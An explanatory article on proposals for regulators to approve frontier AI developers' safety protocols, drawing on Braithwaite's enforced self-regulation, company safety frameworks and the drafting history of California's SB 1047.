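# Regulator approval of safety protocols written by frontier AI developers

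## How developers came to write their own safety rules, and what a regulator could do with them

Regulator approval of safety protocols is a proposal for governing the companies that build the most capable AI models. Each company would write its own rules for testing, securing and releasing its models. A public body would approve or refuse those rules, and a company that broke its approved rules would be breaking the law. The regulation scholar John Braithwaite named this arrangement "enforced self-regulation" long before anyone applied it to AI. The AI laws that American states have passed so far require companies to publish and follow their own rules, but largely leave the companies, rather than a regulator, to decide whether those rules are good enough.

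A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Laws usually define the category by revenue and by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the thresholds at 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The European Union applies its heaviest duties starting at 10²⁵ operations and can also designate smaller models individually. According to estimates that CSIS takes from the research group Epoch AI, three models were above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These counts are rough because developers seldom publish how much compute they used.

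### What a safety protocol contains

A safety protocol is a developer's written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Laws and companies also use the terms safety framework, frontier AI framework, and safety and security protocol. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), for example, the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shows how the parts of a protocol fit together.

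The section begins with a capability threshold. A model crosses it when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Before a new frontier model is first released to outside users, staff test how close it comes to the threshold. They give it extra tools and computing time so that the tests do not understate what other people could get out of it. They also set alert thresholds, meant to let the company respond before a model reaches the critical level.

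A model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards, which may include further safety training, monitoring of use, identity checks on users, and fixes for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). The team tests the safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Google DeepMind treats security separately and recommends "Security Level 2+" for the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy the model. This level starts from a baseline from the research organisation RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government.

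Google may release a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not specify this function further, and Google's own corporate bodies review changes to the text. The main criticism in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, is that the governance section is thin and the company still relies on internal judgment. Staff have considerable discretion. They may consider whether a competitor's public model already has the same capability with weaker safeguards, in which case another release adds little risk. They may also accept less security than the framework recommends if it matches what others apply to similar models.

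Other companies' protocols follow this structure to varying degrees. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. All twelve policies cover accountability and how the company will update the policy, but only eight set conditions for halting development plans.

### From company policy to legal duty

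The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023. In that version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a British research institute. OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024. That same month, twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were also voluntary. In July 2025 there was still no law requiring American developers to publish such plans, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). California's governor signed SB 53 that September, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, and by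 mid-2026 Illinois had approved a similar law, SB 315. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail. Legislators borrowed heavily from the company frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for these laws. Some developers now keep two sets of documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the European code, alongside its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles statutory requirements in separate documents. The text that a state can enforce may therefore differ from a company's best-known framework.

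### Who writes, who judges, and when

Arguments about these documents often conflate three independent questions: who writes the rules, who judges whether they are adequate, and whether that judgment comes before or after the activity. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired a working group on the European code, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework". His objection concerns who judges the rules, so someone who agrees with it can still want companies to write them, believing that they know their own models best. OpenAI's public support in 2023 for licensing powerful models concerned timing, since a licence comes before the activity, and left open whose rules an applicant would have to meet. Anthropic would ideally have third parties determine which safety arguments are adequate, while developers continue to write them.

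Judging whether a protocol is adequate also differs from checking whether a company follows it. The Michigan bill that Phillips-Robins and Singer describe would have an outside auditor check every year whether a company complies with the law and with its own protocol. A developer could pass this audit by following a weak protocol, so long as the protocol covers the subjects that the law lists.

In 2026, OpenAI filled all of these roles itself. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had written the threshold, assessed the model against it and decided the consequence. Two weeks earlier, the company had said that it was rewriting the framework because most of the text dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin,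 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI may well have been right both times, but it did not need a regulator's agreement for either decision.

### Approving a protocol and licensing a model

Under protocol approval, a developer may not do a specified activity, such as releasing frontier models, unless a regulator has decided that its safety protocol is adequate. A model licence is official permission to train or release one particular model. Approval covers the developer's conduct in general, so a company could release several models under one approved protocol without going back to the regulator. Under licensing, the regulator has to weigh evidence about each model and decide on it separately.

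The effect of approval depends on how strictly the protocol constrains the developer. If a regulator approved Google DeepMind's release rule as it stands, Google's own governance function would still decide every release, because the rule requires only that this function find the risk acceptable. A clause that names a test and a pass mark would leave the developer less discretion. A regulator could go further and refuse any protocol that did not commit the developer to submitting the safety case for each model above a threshold. If the regulator could also block the release of those models, approval would be close to licensing.

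### A scale of regimes

The table arranges six regimes by how much control public authorities have over the text of the rules. More control doesn't necessarily mean stricter rules, since a government standard can demand less than a voluntary protocol. Real laws also combine these regimes, for instance by requiring both publication and an audit.

| Regime | Who writes the rules | Who judges whether they are adequate | When |
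|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary protocol | Developer | Developer | Whenever it chooses |
| Publication with enforced adherence | Developer, on subjects the law lists | Developer; a public body checks only adherence | Adherence check follows the conduct |
| Independent audit | Developer | Developer, or the auditor if the law asks for an opinion on adequacy | Usually at intervals, after the conduct |
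| Regulator's power to object | Developer | Regulator, if it decides to step in | Before or after the rules take effect |
| Prior approval | Developer | Regulator, in every case | Before the activity |
| Government-written standard | Government | Government, in drafting the standard | Before the activity; compliance checks may come later |

### One clause under each regime

Suppose a developer's protocol has a clause that forbids releasing any model that crosses the biological-risk threshold until it has passed the safeguard tests. A new model crosses the threshold. In the safeguard tests, people hired to attack it keep extracting dangerous answers, and the engineers need three months to fix the problem. A competitor will release a comparable model next week. The executives can delay the release, change the clause or break it.

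If the protocol is voluntary, they can change the clause that afternoon. Real companies revise their protocols often. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. In the February version, it dropped a commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The imaginary executives could make the same argument. If they break the clause without changing it, employees may protest and customers may leave, but no regulator can enforce the protocol.

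A publication regime gives the clause legal force. If the company releases the model before it passes the tests, a public authority can seek a penalty. The company may still change the clause if it publishes the new wording, so its lawyers would advise it to do that before releasing the model. They might also wish the company had written a vaguer clause, because a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break.

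An independent audit lets someone outside the company check whether it followed its own rules. Illinois requires outside audits, while legislators in California and New York put a similar requirement in their bills and then removed it, according to CSIS. Some developers invite assessors voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under some proposals, the government would license private checkers, called independent verification organisations. An auditor usually cannot rewrite the clause or stop the release. A good auditor would find the failed tests in the company's records and report the breach, perhaps many months after the model's release, but any penalty would still depend on a public authority. If the company had deleted the clause beforehand, an auditor checking only adherence would find no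 breach.

A regulator with a power to object receives the amended clause and can demand changes to it. The company's wording takes effect at once or after a waiting period, depending on the statute, and stands unless the regulator objects. The outcome in the example therefore depends on whether an official reads the amendment in time, understands what the safeguard tests were for and is willing to dispute the change. If the regulator objects and insists on the old clause, a release would breach both the protocol and the regulator's demand, and the law could punish either breach.

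When a regulator must approve changes in advance, its silence leaves the old clause in force instead of letting the new one take effect. The executives, with a week to go, must therefore wait or break the law. A breach could bring a fine, and if the regulator withdrew its approval, the company would lose the right to release frontier models. But the developer still writes the clause and runs the tests, so a regulator that wants to know whether a model really passed has to examine the evidence itself. It would also have to review protocols often. At Anthropic's pace in the first half of 2026, a single developer would have submitted a new version about every five weeks, though a sensible statute would let minor edits through without review.

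Under a government-written standard, an agency or legislature sets the threshold, the safeguard tests and the pass mark for every developer in its jurisdiction, and only that body can change them. Domestic competitors face the same rule, so the executives' best excuse, pressure from competitors, is weaker. They can lobby for a softer standard or argue that their model falls below the threshold, but if they release a model that the standard prohibits, they break the law, even if their own protocol allows it. The government may let developers certify their own compliance, or it may examine and license each model. The company also can't improve the rule on its own. If its researchers devise a better safeguard test, it must still pass the official one until the agency or legislature revises the standard.

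## Enforced self-regulation as John Braithwaite proposed it

Enforced self-regulation was meant to avoid both the rigidity of government-written standards and the looseness of voluntary rules. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed it for mines, drug companies, polluters and company accounts. He was then a criminologist looking for better ways to control corporate crime, and he drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies. He and the legal scholar Ian Ayres later revised the article as a chapter of *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992). The chapter kept the mechanism and most of the argument, and added some options and one more objection.

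### Better inspectors inside the company

Braithwaite started from the belief that governments would never afford enough inspectors, and that companies often had better ones. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters usually came twice a year, unannounced, and stayed for more than a week. The government's health department sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. Company inspectors could also set traps. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff would assume an error and write down 100 percent if a test showed a drug at 80 percent strength. To find out, he slipped weak samples into the tests, which a government inspector had no legal power to do.

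A company that can find its own problems may still not want to fix them. Braithwaite thought a voluntary programme would stop violations that cost the company money and some that cost it nothing, but that managers would commonly ignore the more expensive recommendations. He wanted to use insiders' knowledge of the company without relying on its goodwill.

### How the model works

The government orders each company to write rules for its own circumstances. Braithwaite's main illustration was accounting. Many countries required "true and fair" accounts, and a company in court could easily find an expert to say its accounts met that standard. A detailed national rule would be easier to enforce but could not suit both a bank and a manufacturer. If each company wrote its own accounting rules and an agency ratified them, any breach of them would count as unacceptable accounting.

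Citizens' groups and other interested parties then have a chance to comment on the draft before the agency approves it or sends it back as too lax. The legislature sets a minimum. For coal mines, Braithwaite suggested that it could tell the agency to refuse any rules no safer than the existing federal Act, or to run the approval process to halve deaths and injuries by a given year.

Above the minimum, the rules can be stricter for some companies than for others. Braithwaite took the reasoning from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. A company that considers only costs complies when compliance costs less than the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught. As the standard tightens, the cost of compliance climbs steeply while the expected penalty hardly changes, so more companies risk breaking the rule. Past some point, a stricter standard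 makes the industry's overall performance worse, and a company with an old plant reaches that point sooner than one about to build a new factory. An agency that approves rules company by company can demand more from those that can comply cheaply.

Most of the enforcement then happens inside the company, which must set up an independent compliance group. The group's director reports to the chief executive or to an audit committee of the board. Compliance staff in a subsidiary answer to their superior in the compliance group, who hires and fires them and sets their bonuses. Braithwaite had seen a version of this in American drug companies, where the quality director signed a written decision on every batch and only the company president could overrule it, also in writing. Ayres and Braithwaite would add outside or worker representatives to the group where feasible, such as a union member on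 a workplace safety group.

When the group finds a violation, management must correct it and act on any recommendation to discipline the people responsible. If management refuses, the compliance director must tell the regulator, and failing to do so is a crime. The group's routine reports stay confidential only as long as the company follows the group's advice. Braithwaite allowed this confidentiality because he accepted the drug industry's argument that staff who expect officials to read their reports will write them for public relations.

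Government inspectors mostly audit the compliance group. They check that it is independent, look at how many violators the company has disciplined, and make occasional spot checks of their own. The state prosecutes breaches of the approved rules and concentrates on companies that keep overruling their compliance group. A law that required nothing beyond approval of AI safety protocols would therefore adopt only about half of Braithwaite's model.

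### Mines, airlines and drug laboratories

Braithwaite had working examples of each half, but no scheme that fully combined them. In civil aviation, an airline opening a new route proposes the flight path, the altitude of approach and the survival equipment, and the national authority approves them. In Australia, a breach could lead to prison. Braithwaite expected approval of a common route such as New York to London to be routine, but he thought unusual routes needed painstaking review. He partly blamed a failure of such review for the crash of an Air New Zealand plane in Antarctica with 257 people aboard.

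American mine safety law came closest to Braithwaite's idea of privately written rules with public enforcement. A mine operator could ask to replace a federal safety standard with an alternative that protected miners at least as well, and the Mine Safety and Health Administration had granted about 600 such petitions since 1977. Operators also submitted their own plans for ventilation, dust control and roof support. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days in prison for not following the approved roof plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and a government had ratified.

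Braithwaite based the other half of his model, in which companies enforce the rules, on drug-testing laboratories. In 1978, after allegations that companies had replaced animals that fell ill during drug trials, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required every testing laboratory to have a quality assurance unit that reported to management and enforced the government's rules.

Two of Braithwaite's environmental examples bear on AI law. Companies that stored oil had to write a plan for preventing spills and could pay $5,000 a day for departing from it, but the Environmental Protection Agency read the plan only if a spill occurred. Until then, an engineer's certificate was enough. Apart from that certificate, this is close to a publication regime. In the second example, Chrysler had departed from the specifications in its approved application to sell cars. It argued that the cars still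 met federal emission limits, and it lost. By the same logic, a developer that skipped a test in its approved protocol could not defend itself by showing that the model turned out to be harmless.

### Eleven advantages

Six of the advantages Braithwaite listed concern the rules. The rules would fit the company, change faster than general rules, leave room for better methods, and cover more hazards than government rules did. The people who wrote them would be more committed to them, and the company would follow one rulebook instead of its own and the government's.

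Braithwaite's argument about speed relies on a change for one company setting no precedent for others. Under a general rule, an agency that lets one company drop an outdated test has to worry that others will demand the same concession or cite it in court. He argued that this worry disappears if every company has its own rules. That seems too optimistic for close competitors. Google DeepMind's framework already takes rivals' security into account, and a developer would surely bring up other companies' approved clauses when negotiating its own.

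The remaining five concern enforcement. Business would bear more of the cost of its own regulation. Company inspectors would catch more offenders, and companies would discipline more of them because government auditors would be checking for toughness. Prosecutors would win more cases, since the rules would be precise and an overruled compliance report would make good evidence. Managers would usually find it easier to comply than to fight. Braithwaite's example was Kepone, a pesticide that earned Allied Chemical about $600,000 a year. Its illegal discharge into the James River cost the company almost $30 million, and the chief executive had not known what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite thought a compliance director with a duty to report would have forced an early remedy.

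Braithwaite's claims about how the scheme would work were all predictions, because nobody had tried the whole of it. He had seen good compliance groups at work, and he called for research on the partial examples that existed.

### Objections and replies

He also listed nine weaknesses. The table gives six of them, followed by the one that Ayres and Braithwaite added.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
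| Business would capture the process more easily, because national campaigners will not fight over one company's rules | Local people may: miners' protests had made the agency reverse approvals of roof plans. Some limits, such as the maximum level of coal dust, should stay national and non-negotiable |
| Companies would face delay and paperwork | Reputable companies already write such rules, and savings elsewhere could offset the cost of approval |
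| Courts might not treat private rules as law | American law already did so in places, as the roof-plan case showed |
| Different rules for different companies would weaken the law's moral force | Agencies must insist on the common minimum, and more convictions would strengthen the law's authority |
| Companies would gain too much power over employees | They already punish staff under their own policies; approval would give an elected government a veto |
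| Managers often cannot make a large organisation obey | Approved rules carry the state's authority as well as the company's |
| Government inspectors would sometimes cost society less than company ones | True where companies are small, or where inspectors spread good ideas from one company to the next, as in nursing homes |

Braithwaite had a weaker answer to the objection that companies would write rules they could evade. He expected company lawyers to spend more time on the text than any official, and to slip in provisions whose implications the agency missed. He replied that general rules have loopholes too, and that lawyers exploit complexity more than anything else, so simple rules written for one company would probably be no worse. He admitted that only evidence could settle the question.

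Readers of his drafts worried most about the independence of the compliance group. Braithwaite conceded that no set of guarantees would be complete, since executives who lost control of the group's budget could still refuse its travel requests and assign it bad offices. But he had seen compliance groups in drug companies win arguments against executives who put profit first. The miners who inspected American coal mines before each shift also regularly recorded serious violations in a book they knew government inspectors would read. He added that a chief executive is partly a politician, who has to avoid antagonising important departments all the time. This is reasonable evidence that independence is possible, but weaker evidence that it is common, because much of it came from executives describing their own companies.

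### Which companies, and how many rulebooks

The remaining objection was the cost of approval, since an agency may have to read thousands of rulebooks if every company has its own. Braithwaite was somewhat reassured by the mines, where approving most plans took a couple of person-days once the system had settled down, though an innovative plan could take up to thirty. About 90 percent of dust-control plans were just the agency's own questionnaire, filled in by the company. He expected companies to copy large blocks of text from one another or from trade associations, so that fairly junior officials could handle the routine cases. He guessed that the scheme would still save money overall, mainly on inspection, but granted that scrutinising so many rulebooks might cost more than simpler rules saved.

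The model suited large companies best, because a small one can't support an independent compliance group. Government inspectors would go on checking small firms directly, and medium-sized firms could perhaps choose between government inspection and their own compliance group. Small firms could still have approved rules by adopting a standard package or copying another company's rules from a public register. Ayres and Braithwaite also suggested default rules that would apply unless a company won approval for its own. A regulator could deliberately make the defaults strict, so that companies had to come forward and justify anything different.

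Braithwaite preferred voluntary self-regulation where little is at stake, because it is cheap. In the 1992 book, Ayres and Braithwaite place enforced self-regulation in the middle of a range of responses and do not claim that it is desirable in most circumstances. A regulator can threaten to move to harsher responses if an industry does not cooperate.

### Three neighbouring models

Under pure self-regulation, a company writes and polices its own rules, and the state doesn't enforce them. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, classifies developers' voluntary safety policies as pure self-regulation. According to a chapter in *Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite's article was significant because it recognised what business could contribute while keeping the state central to setting norms, monitoring and enforcement.

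Under enforced self-regulation, the government negotiates with each company separately. Co-regulation usually means that an industry association writes a common code and government oversees or ratifies it. As an example of co-regulation, Ayres and Braithwaite cite an Australian supermarket code, negotiated with a government commission and consumer groups, under which a customer who finds a wrong price at the checkout gets the item free.

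Enforced self-regulation is harder to distinguish from management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, use that term for laws that make companies plan how to reach a public goal, and they note that it resembles Braithwaite's idea. Only some of these laws require approval of the plan. American meat processors must identify the points where contamination can occur and set limits for each, but they don't need prior approval of their plans. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plans. Enforced self-regulation is narrower because an agency must approve the rules and the company must follow them.

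### Do the conditions hold for frontier AI?

The small number of companies makes enforced self-regulation more practical. METR's comparison covered only twelve developers' policies, and a company above the $500 million revenue threshold can afford a compliance group. Even frequent revisions would be manageable in theory. If twelve developers each submitted a new version every five weeks, as Anthropic did for part of 2026, and each review took the thirty person-days of an innovative mine plan, the agency would need about seventeen full-time reviewers. But that figure is probably too low, because a frontier protocol is harder to judge than a mine plan. Braithwaite's savings also came from routine cases that junior officials could approve. Few AI protocols are routine so far, so a regulator would have to treat most of them as exceptional cases, like the flight to Antarctica.

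Braithwaite's model assumes that companies know more than their regulators, and this holds for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should have a role in specifying safety practices because they tend to have more information, resources and AI expertise than regulators. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that regulators commonly draw on private expertise, but argues that self-regulation alone will probably not be enough for frontier models. The same imbalance makes approval difficult. Coglianese and Lazer argue that if companies' interests diverge from the public's, a regulator needs to see the data behind a plan and have the technical skill to check that the plan fits the data. They cite a 2002 government report which found that American meat inspectors, though present in every plant, typically lacked the expertise to evaluate plans for controlling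 contamination. It is unclear whether an AI regulator could do better.

Fast change only partly supports enforced self-regulation. It is a good reason not to fix technical tests in a statute. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warns that such rules may go out of date and lock in poor practices. However, Braithwaite expected company rules to be simple and precise because each company faces "a finite and known set of circumstances". That roughly describes a coal mine, but not a developer training a model with capabilities that nobody has yet measured. Such a developer may have good reasons for writing a vague clause as well as bad ones.

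In an appendix, Braithwaite sketched an alternative for situations that rules can't anticipate. Staff would write down each hard question and pass it up the company until someone could settle it from earlier cases, with the chief executive as the final authority within the company. The regulator would read the decisions and could overturn them. Braithwaite did not advocate this at the time, because important details were missing. This approach might suit decisions about releasing new models better than a long rulebook would.

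Internal independence is the most doubtful condition. Braithwaite argued that a drug company's president would rarely overrule the quality director, because one batch is a minor matter to a president and the consequences of injuring customers are terrible. Holding back a frontier model can delay a company's main product for months while competitors release theirs, so the chief executive has a much stronger reason to overrule the safety staff. Published protocols do little to show how often that would happen. Google DeepMind's unspecified governance function, for example, could be a strong internal check or a very weak one. A regulator could refuse to approve a protocol until it listed who can stop a release and who may dismiss those people. Braithwaite considered the compliance director's criminal liability for staying silent the best guarantee of independence, but the legislature would have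 to create that liability.

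## California's SB 1047: enforceable protocols without prior approval

SB 1047, often cited as the closest lawmakers have come to regulator approval of AI safety protocols, would have made those protocols enforceable without requiring a public body to approve them. No earlier draft required approval either. The bill did include much of the other half of Braithwaite's model, which is enforcement inside the company. Senior staff would have been responsible for compliance, and an outside auditor would have checked on them. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in the California legislature in February 2024. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

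SB 1047 would have required developers to send the state attorney general a copy of their safety plans, but nobody would have had to approve them. News coverage made this easy to miss. For example, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that developers would have had to submit their plans to the attorney general, which sounds like applying for permission.

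### What a developer had to do

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), most of a developer's duties began before training. The developer had to write a safety protocol describing how it would test the model, when it would shut the model down and how it could change the protocol later. The protocol also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. A protocol that only promised to "apply appropriate safeguards" would probably have been too vague.

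The developer then had to implement the protocol as written, review it every year, publish it and send a copy to the attorney general. The developer could redact the published text to protect public safety, trade secrets or confidential information, but the attorney general could demand the full version. The developer could make material changes without anyone's consent but had to publish the revised protocol within 30 days.

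Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", keep detailed records of the tests and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, whatever its protocol allowed. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report.

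The remaining check was the developer's own certification that it had followed its protocol. Within 30 days of a model's first release, and every year after that, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general. The statement had to address the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm.

The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds, written binding rules for auditors and issued safety guidance, all subject to the Board's approval before taking effect. Developers would have had to consider the guidance, but the Board would have had no role in reviewing their protocols.

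### How a court could have judged a protocol

A court could still have ruled on whether a protocol was good enough, but only in a lawsuit. The protocol had to set out measures that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. Nathan Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that reasonable care is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill.

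Section 22606(b) listed what a court should consider:

- the quality of the protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- whether it was better or worse, on paper and in practice, than the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

Under the bill, these considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not defend itself simply by showing that it had followed its own rules.

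Under SB 1047, the imaginary executives whose model keeps failing its safeguard tests could have deleted the clause requiring those tests as easily as under a publication regime. But if they had released the model and someone had then used it in an attack, the attorney general could have argued that the new protocol was poor, that competitors still required such tests and that the company had known about the failures. A court could well have found that the company had not taken reasonable care.

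The comparison with competitors would have helped only if some competitors had good protocols. If every developer had dropped the tests, dropping them would have looked normal. A judge or jury would also have faced the same technical question as an approving regulator. They would have known what had gone wrong, but usually too late to prevent it.

The auditor might have considered the question earlier, because auditors had to measure compliance with all of the bill's requirements, including the vague one about reasonable care, as Anthropic (2024) pointed out in a letter to Newsom on 21 August. Developers had to commission the audit but did not have to adopt its recommendations.

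### Thresholds and penalties

The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million. "Critical harm" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

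The maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for each later one. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or harm to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to reach $500 million. Even so, $10 million is small compared with the cost of a three-month delay to a company's main product, and a company that thought it might escape detection would give the penalty even less weight. The attorney general could also seek damages, which might have been a stronger deterrent.

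Under SB 1047, a developer that skipped a promised test on a harmless model would still have broken the law, like Chrysler in Braithwaite's example, but would have paid no civil penalty.

### How the drafts changed

Earlier drafts gave officials more to do. The 8 April draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. It could point out, for instance, that the model would be no more capable than a smaller one that plainly lacked such capabilities. The developer, not an official, made the determination and certified its reasons under penalty of perjury to a new Frontier Model Division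 in the state's Department of Technology. It was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

A developer that could not make the determination had to write a protocol and send the Division a copy. The Division would review yearly certifications, publish summaries and advise the attorney general about possible violations. It could not approve or refuse a protocol, but developers had to implement its guidance, and their protocols had to meet any criteria the guidance set.

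By the California Legislature's draft of 5 June, the determination had become a "limited duty exemption", and the developer had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model was not hazardous. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of a catch-22, in which a developer had to know what a model could do before training it but could find out only by training it. The Chamber exaggerated, since a developer without an exemption could still train a model if it had a protocol and other safeguards. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed that judging a model before it existed made no sense. It removed the exemption, so every covered model needed a protocol.

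The same committee brought the bill closest to prior approval. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a private auditor accredited by the Division before using or releasing a model. The auditor would in effect have been an independent verification organisation with a veto over release. The committee still insisted that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime", which was true in that the state would not have made the decision itself. Legislators added the requirement on 20 June and replaced it with yearly audits in the draft of 3 July.

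On 15 August, legislators removed the Division and the penalty of perjury from the bill, and limited the main civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The bill now required developers to record specific tests before release, rather than name them before training. Legislators also added the list of considerations for judging reasonable care, although the April draft had already required the Division to write similar ones into proposed jury instructions.

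One of the August changes instead removed a limit on injunctions, which the July draft had allowed only against models that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Calvin called this a simplification, because California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

| Draft | What the developer needed before release | Official guidance | Who received the protocol | Civil penalty without harm or imminent threat |
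|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Its own safety determination, or a protocol and safeguards | Binding | Frontier Model Division | Yes |
| 20 June | A protocol, safeguards and, from 2028, a private auditor's certificate | Developer must consider it | Frontier Model Division | Yes, from 2026 |
| 3 July | A protocol and safeguards, with yearly audits from 2028 | Developer must consider it | Frontier Model Division | Yes, from 2026 |
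| Final text | A protocol and safeguards, with yearly audits from 2026 | Developer must consider it | The public and the attorney general | No |

When Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, California's publication law, it criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. That description fits SB 1047's April draft better than its final version. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which covers the bill as amended in August, notes that developers could decide how to carry out their protocols.

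### Between an audit and a power to object

The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summarized most of the required safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Those safeguards amount to a publication regime, and the yearly audit moves the bill one row further along the scale of regimes. The ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk goes beyond both rows because it was a government-written standard, though one far too general for an engineer to work out which tests to run.

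The power to seek injunctions would have given the attorney general something close to a power to object. An attorney general who thought a new protocol too weak could have asked a judge to stop the training or release of a model before any harm occurred, but the developer's protocol would have stood until the judge agreed. The final bill therefore falls between an independent audit and a power to object. How close it came to the latter would have depended on how often the attorney general went to court and whether the office had staff able to identify weak protocols.

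### Anthropic's case against enforcement before harm

In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill only if legislators amended it. It objected mainly that the state could sue over an inadequate protocol, and win large penalties, before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic doubted that officials knew enough to judge adequacy. Its own leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under the policy still exposed many ambiguities. The Frontier Model Division would have had no experience of building frontier models. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the division would be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, and that companies would have to comply anyway.

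Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol, but the state "should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". Before any harm, the state could act only if a company failed to adopt, publish or implement a protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if flaws in its protocol had materially contributed to it. Anthropic justified this by arguing that a developer can train a model to avoid helping a terrorist plan an attack, whereas a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product to plan one.

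This is a good argument against detailed official standards in 2024, but a weaker one against any outside review, because a reviewer could have asked how Anthropic meant to fix the ambiguities it had found. Deterrence is also limited, because a catastrophe could cost far more than the company responsible could pay.

The August amendments gave Anthropic about half of what it wanted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. It was still worried about injunctions and the binding rules for auditors. Amodei also conceded that with transparency alone, companies could announce very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He thought more prescriptive rules might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years; the two-year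 mark passed in August 2026.

### Other supporters and opponents

Supporters mostly argued that the bill asked companies to do what they had already promised. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers claimed to follow. Anthropic agreed that such procedures were worth putting into law, because some companies had no protocol and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs.

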